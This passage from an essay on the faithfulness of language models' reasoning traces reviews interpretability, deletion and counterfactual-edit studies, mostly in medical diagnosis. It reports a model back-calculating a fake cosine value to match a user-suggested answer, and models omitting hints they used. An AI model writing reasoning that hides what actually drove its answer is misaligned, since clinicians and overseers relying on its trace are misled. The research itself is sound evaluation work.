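In one of two written arithmetic examples that the same study compares, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

In the other case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine, at least not directly, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. According to the graph, the model worked out which number gives 4 when multiplied by 5. It then wrote that number, 0.8, as the cosine. The written calculation runs from the cosine to the final answer, although the model got the cosine from the suggested answer.

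The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5. Suppressing each one moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the cosine calculation ended at whatever the new suggestion was, while the square root of 64 always came out as 8.

Anyone can do this last check without seeing inside the model. For example, a researcher could tell a model that a colleague suspects pneumonia in the breathless woman, then run the case again with a colleague who suspects a clot. It is legitimate for the diagnosis to change with the colleague's opinion, but if it does and the trace gives only her symptoms as the reason, the trace leaves out something that affected the answer.

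Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how often reasoning models mention the hints they use. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, summarise the result as 1% to 20% of cases. A coder who finds no mention of a hint in a trace therefore can't conclude that the model ignored it.

### Removing sentences from a trace

Basu and Chakraborty tested traces by deleting one sentence at a time and checking whether the model's answer changed. One of their medical examples involves a 61-year-old man with kidney failure and a net-like rash on his feet two weeks after a heart catheter procedure. He also had a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The diagnosis was cholesterol embolism, in which fragments from an artery wall block smaller vessels.

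On medical exam questions, deleting written steps changed the answer in under 2% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6-R, 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for the reasoning version of Grok-4. Basu and Chakraborty argue that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason depend most on their written steps. This fits o4-mini's results on the other five tasks, where deletions changed the answer in 74% to 88% of cases. But Grok-4, which Basu and Chakraborty class among the models with mostly ornamental reasoning, changed its answer twice as often as o4-mini on the medical questions. So a result from arithmetic or film reviews may not apply to diagnosis.

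A low share is also hard to interpret. Suppose a trace includes the sentence "Eosinophilia suggests an embolism". After that sentence is deleted, the model can still read about the eosinophils in the question. The test shows that the model didn't need the sentence, but the model may still have relied on the finding.

A trace can also contain more than one sufficient argument, so deleting one step may not change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if there are *k* independent routes to an answer, deleting a step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them. When GPT-5.4 judged film reviews, only 0.1% of deletions changed its answer, which they say would imply an absurd 1,000 routes.

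This reply doesn't work, because deleting a sentence should change the answer only if no sufficient argument is left. Suppose the rash after the procedure is enough for the diagnosis, and the eosinophils together with the kidney failure are also enough. Deleting any one sentence leaves at least one of these arguments intact, so the share of deletions that change the answer is zero. A physician with two good reasons for a diagnosis would also appear not to rely on either one if they were removed one at a time.

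Other results in the paper suggest that how much the written steps matter depends on the problem. Deleting a sentence from Claude Opus's written reasoning changed its answer 3% of the time when a made-up film review had one clear cue, and 35% of the time when the cues conflicted, as in a review that praised the story but not the acting. If diagnosis works similarly, a trace may matter more when a patient's findings conflict. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary had little effect, raising the share of deletions that changed its answer from 14% to 15%.

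*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Afolabi and colleagues on medical multiple-choice questions. Removing a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time, and removals improved the model's predictions about as often as they harmed them. If the predictions had depended on sound reasoning in the steps, removing steps should mostly have made them worse.

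### Changing the question

To test whether a model uses a clinical finding, researchers have to change that finding. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions by changing the patient's age or sex, negating a clinical statement, or reversing a word such as "mild" or "acute". For an average of 72.9% of these edits across 11 openly available models, the answer stayed the same and the trace didn't mention the new detail.

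In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose the same drug, and its trace still discussed acute mountain sickness.

Keeping the original answer after an edit was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found it still defensible in 98.5% of them. The evidence against the traces is therefore mostly what they leave out. A trace that discusses the acute illness when the question is about the chronic one is clearly wrong. But a trace that doesn't mention that the patient is now 70 instead of 30 may only be omitting an irrelevant detail, as a physician would. The 72.9% figure counts both kinds of trace.

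A low figure isn't always good either. Meditron-7B had the lowest figure, 26%, but it was also the least accurate model, with 24% of its answers correct. It changed its answer after 44% of the edits that altered clinical evidence, which looks more like instability than careful reading.

The study also found that corrupting a trace left accuracy about the same, as did asking for an answer with no reasoning. These results are stronger evidence that the models didn't need their traces. Most of the models were small, though, and exam questions can often be answered from recall. The study included GPT-4o and two other commercial models, whose answers changed in a similar way after the edits, but the researchers didn't have those three models' traces.

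### Good explanations for right diagnoses

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, draw a much more favourable conclusion from explanations. They gave ten models the records of 300 patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans and laboratory results. Pairs of specialists had agreed on a diagnosis for each patient and explained their reasoning. The models gave a diagnosis and justified it, and a jury of three language models scored both from 1 to 5.

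The two scores had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by 3 points or more. Bassett and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully settle whether models reason like physicians, but they conclude that such a close match "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

A written trace doesn't show how the answer was reached. A program could identify diseases purely by resemblance to earlier patients, then look up the standard justification for its diagnosis and fill in the patient's findings. When the diagnosis is right, the justification will resemble the specialists' reasoning, and both the diagnosis and the justification will score high. When the diagnosis is wrong, the justification will support the wrong disease, and both will score low. The two scores would agree closely even though the program reached every diagnosis by pattern matching alone.

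The scoring method makes a match more likely. The reasoning score measured how closely a model's causal story and deciding findings agreed with the specialists', and close agreement is hard to achieve when arguing for a different disease. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the jury saw the specialists' reasoning. If the jury saw only their diagnosis, it had little basis for judging an explanation except whether the explanation supported that diagnosis.

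One published example shows how lenient even specialists could be in their scoring. They gave 5 out of 5 to the model's explanation for a patient who had suddenly developed weakness on the right side and difficulty speaking because of a blocked artery in the brain. A bleed can cause the same symptoms, so the specialists' own reasoning included the fact that the scan showed no bleeding. The model wrote only that the scan "would help rule out haemorrhage", without giving the result. It also called the symptoms "classic", which suggests recognition, if it suggests any strategy.

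Language models can write convincing reasoning for an answer they already have, and developers use this ability to make training data. The hypothesis-testing examples used to train Citrus came from a procedure in which one participant knew the correct diagnosis. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, used a similar method to train a model that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit. They gave a larger model the patient's history and, as private guidance, a correct diagnosis, and had it write reasoning that led from one to the other. They then trained their own model to write such reasoning before predicting a diagnosis from the history alone.

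In the Johannesburg study, the hospital's physicians recorded diagnoses without reasons, so they have no reasoning scores. As a check, a language model could write a justification for each of these diagnoses, and the same jury could score it. The justifications could not have produced the diagnoses, because a different author would have written them months later. If the reasoning and diagnosis scores still correlated at about 0.85, the original correlation would be no evidence of how the models reached their diagnoses.

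The correlation counts against the possibility that the models attached generic medical prose to whatever they diagnosed, because it shows that their explanations fit their diagnoses. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* argues that faithfulness needs its own score because a correct and complete explanation may still have played no part in producing the answer.

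### What researchers can do to a model but not to a physician

Most of the evidence about how physicians reason consists of what they say and how their answers change when researchers change the case. Researchers can collect both kinds of evidence for models too, and they can also interfere with a model's reasoning directly.

| Method | Physicians | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Record reasoning during the task | Think-aloud protocol | Reasoning trace |
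| Ask for an explanation afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Change one detail of a case and repeat it | Usually with a different group, because people remember the case | With the same model, as often as needed |
| Delete or rewrite a step in the reasoning | No | Yes, if the researchers can edit the trace |
| Suppress a candidate diagnosis | No | Yes, with access to the model's internal activity |

Ericsson and Simon could say which verbal reports to trust because they had a theory of human short-term memory, supported by evidence from many other tasks. Researchers can use that theory with physicians, but it doesn't apply to language models, which can write out steps they don't need and use information they never mention. A trace that a model writes before its answer therefore deserves less automatic trust than a physician's think-aloud protocol, even though the two look alike.

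Interventions could change an answer simply by disrupting the model. A trace with a missing sentence may be unlike anything the model would write, and suppressing features puts the model in an unusual state. The preeclampsia result is convincing partly because the new question was sensible for the rival diagnosis, whereas disruption alone might have produced an unrelated question.

Most hospitals could not suppress features in a commercial model, but they could run simpler tests. Basu and Chakraborty say their deletion test costs one or two dollars per model for each kind of task.

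To test whether a model is using a finding to test a diagnosis, researchers should change the finding in both the question and the trace. Suppose a model rejects pneumonia as an explanation for the woman's breathlessness because she has no fever. Researchers could give her a high fever in the question, change the matching sentence in the trace, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If they changed only the trace, the model could still read in the question that she had no fever. For comparison, they would also need to change something irrelevant, such as the colour of her coat. If adding the fever made the model take pneumonia more seriously and changing the coat didn't, that would be good evidence that the model was using the fever to test the diagnosis.
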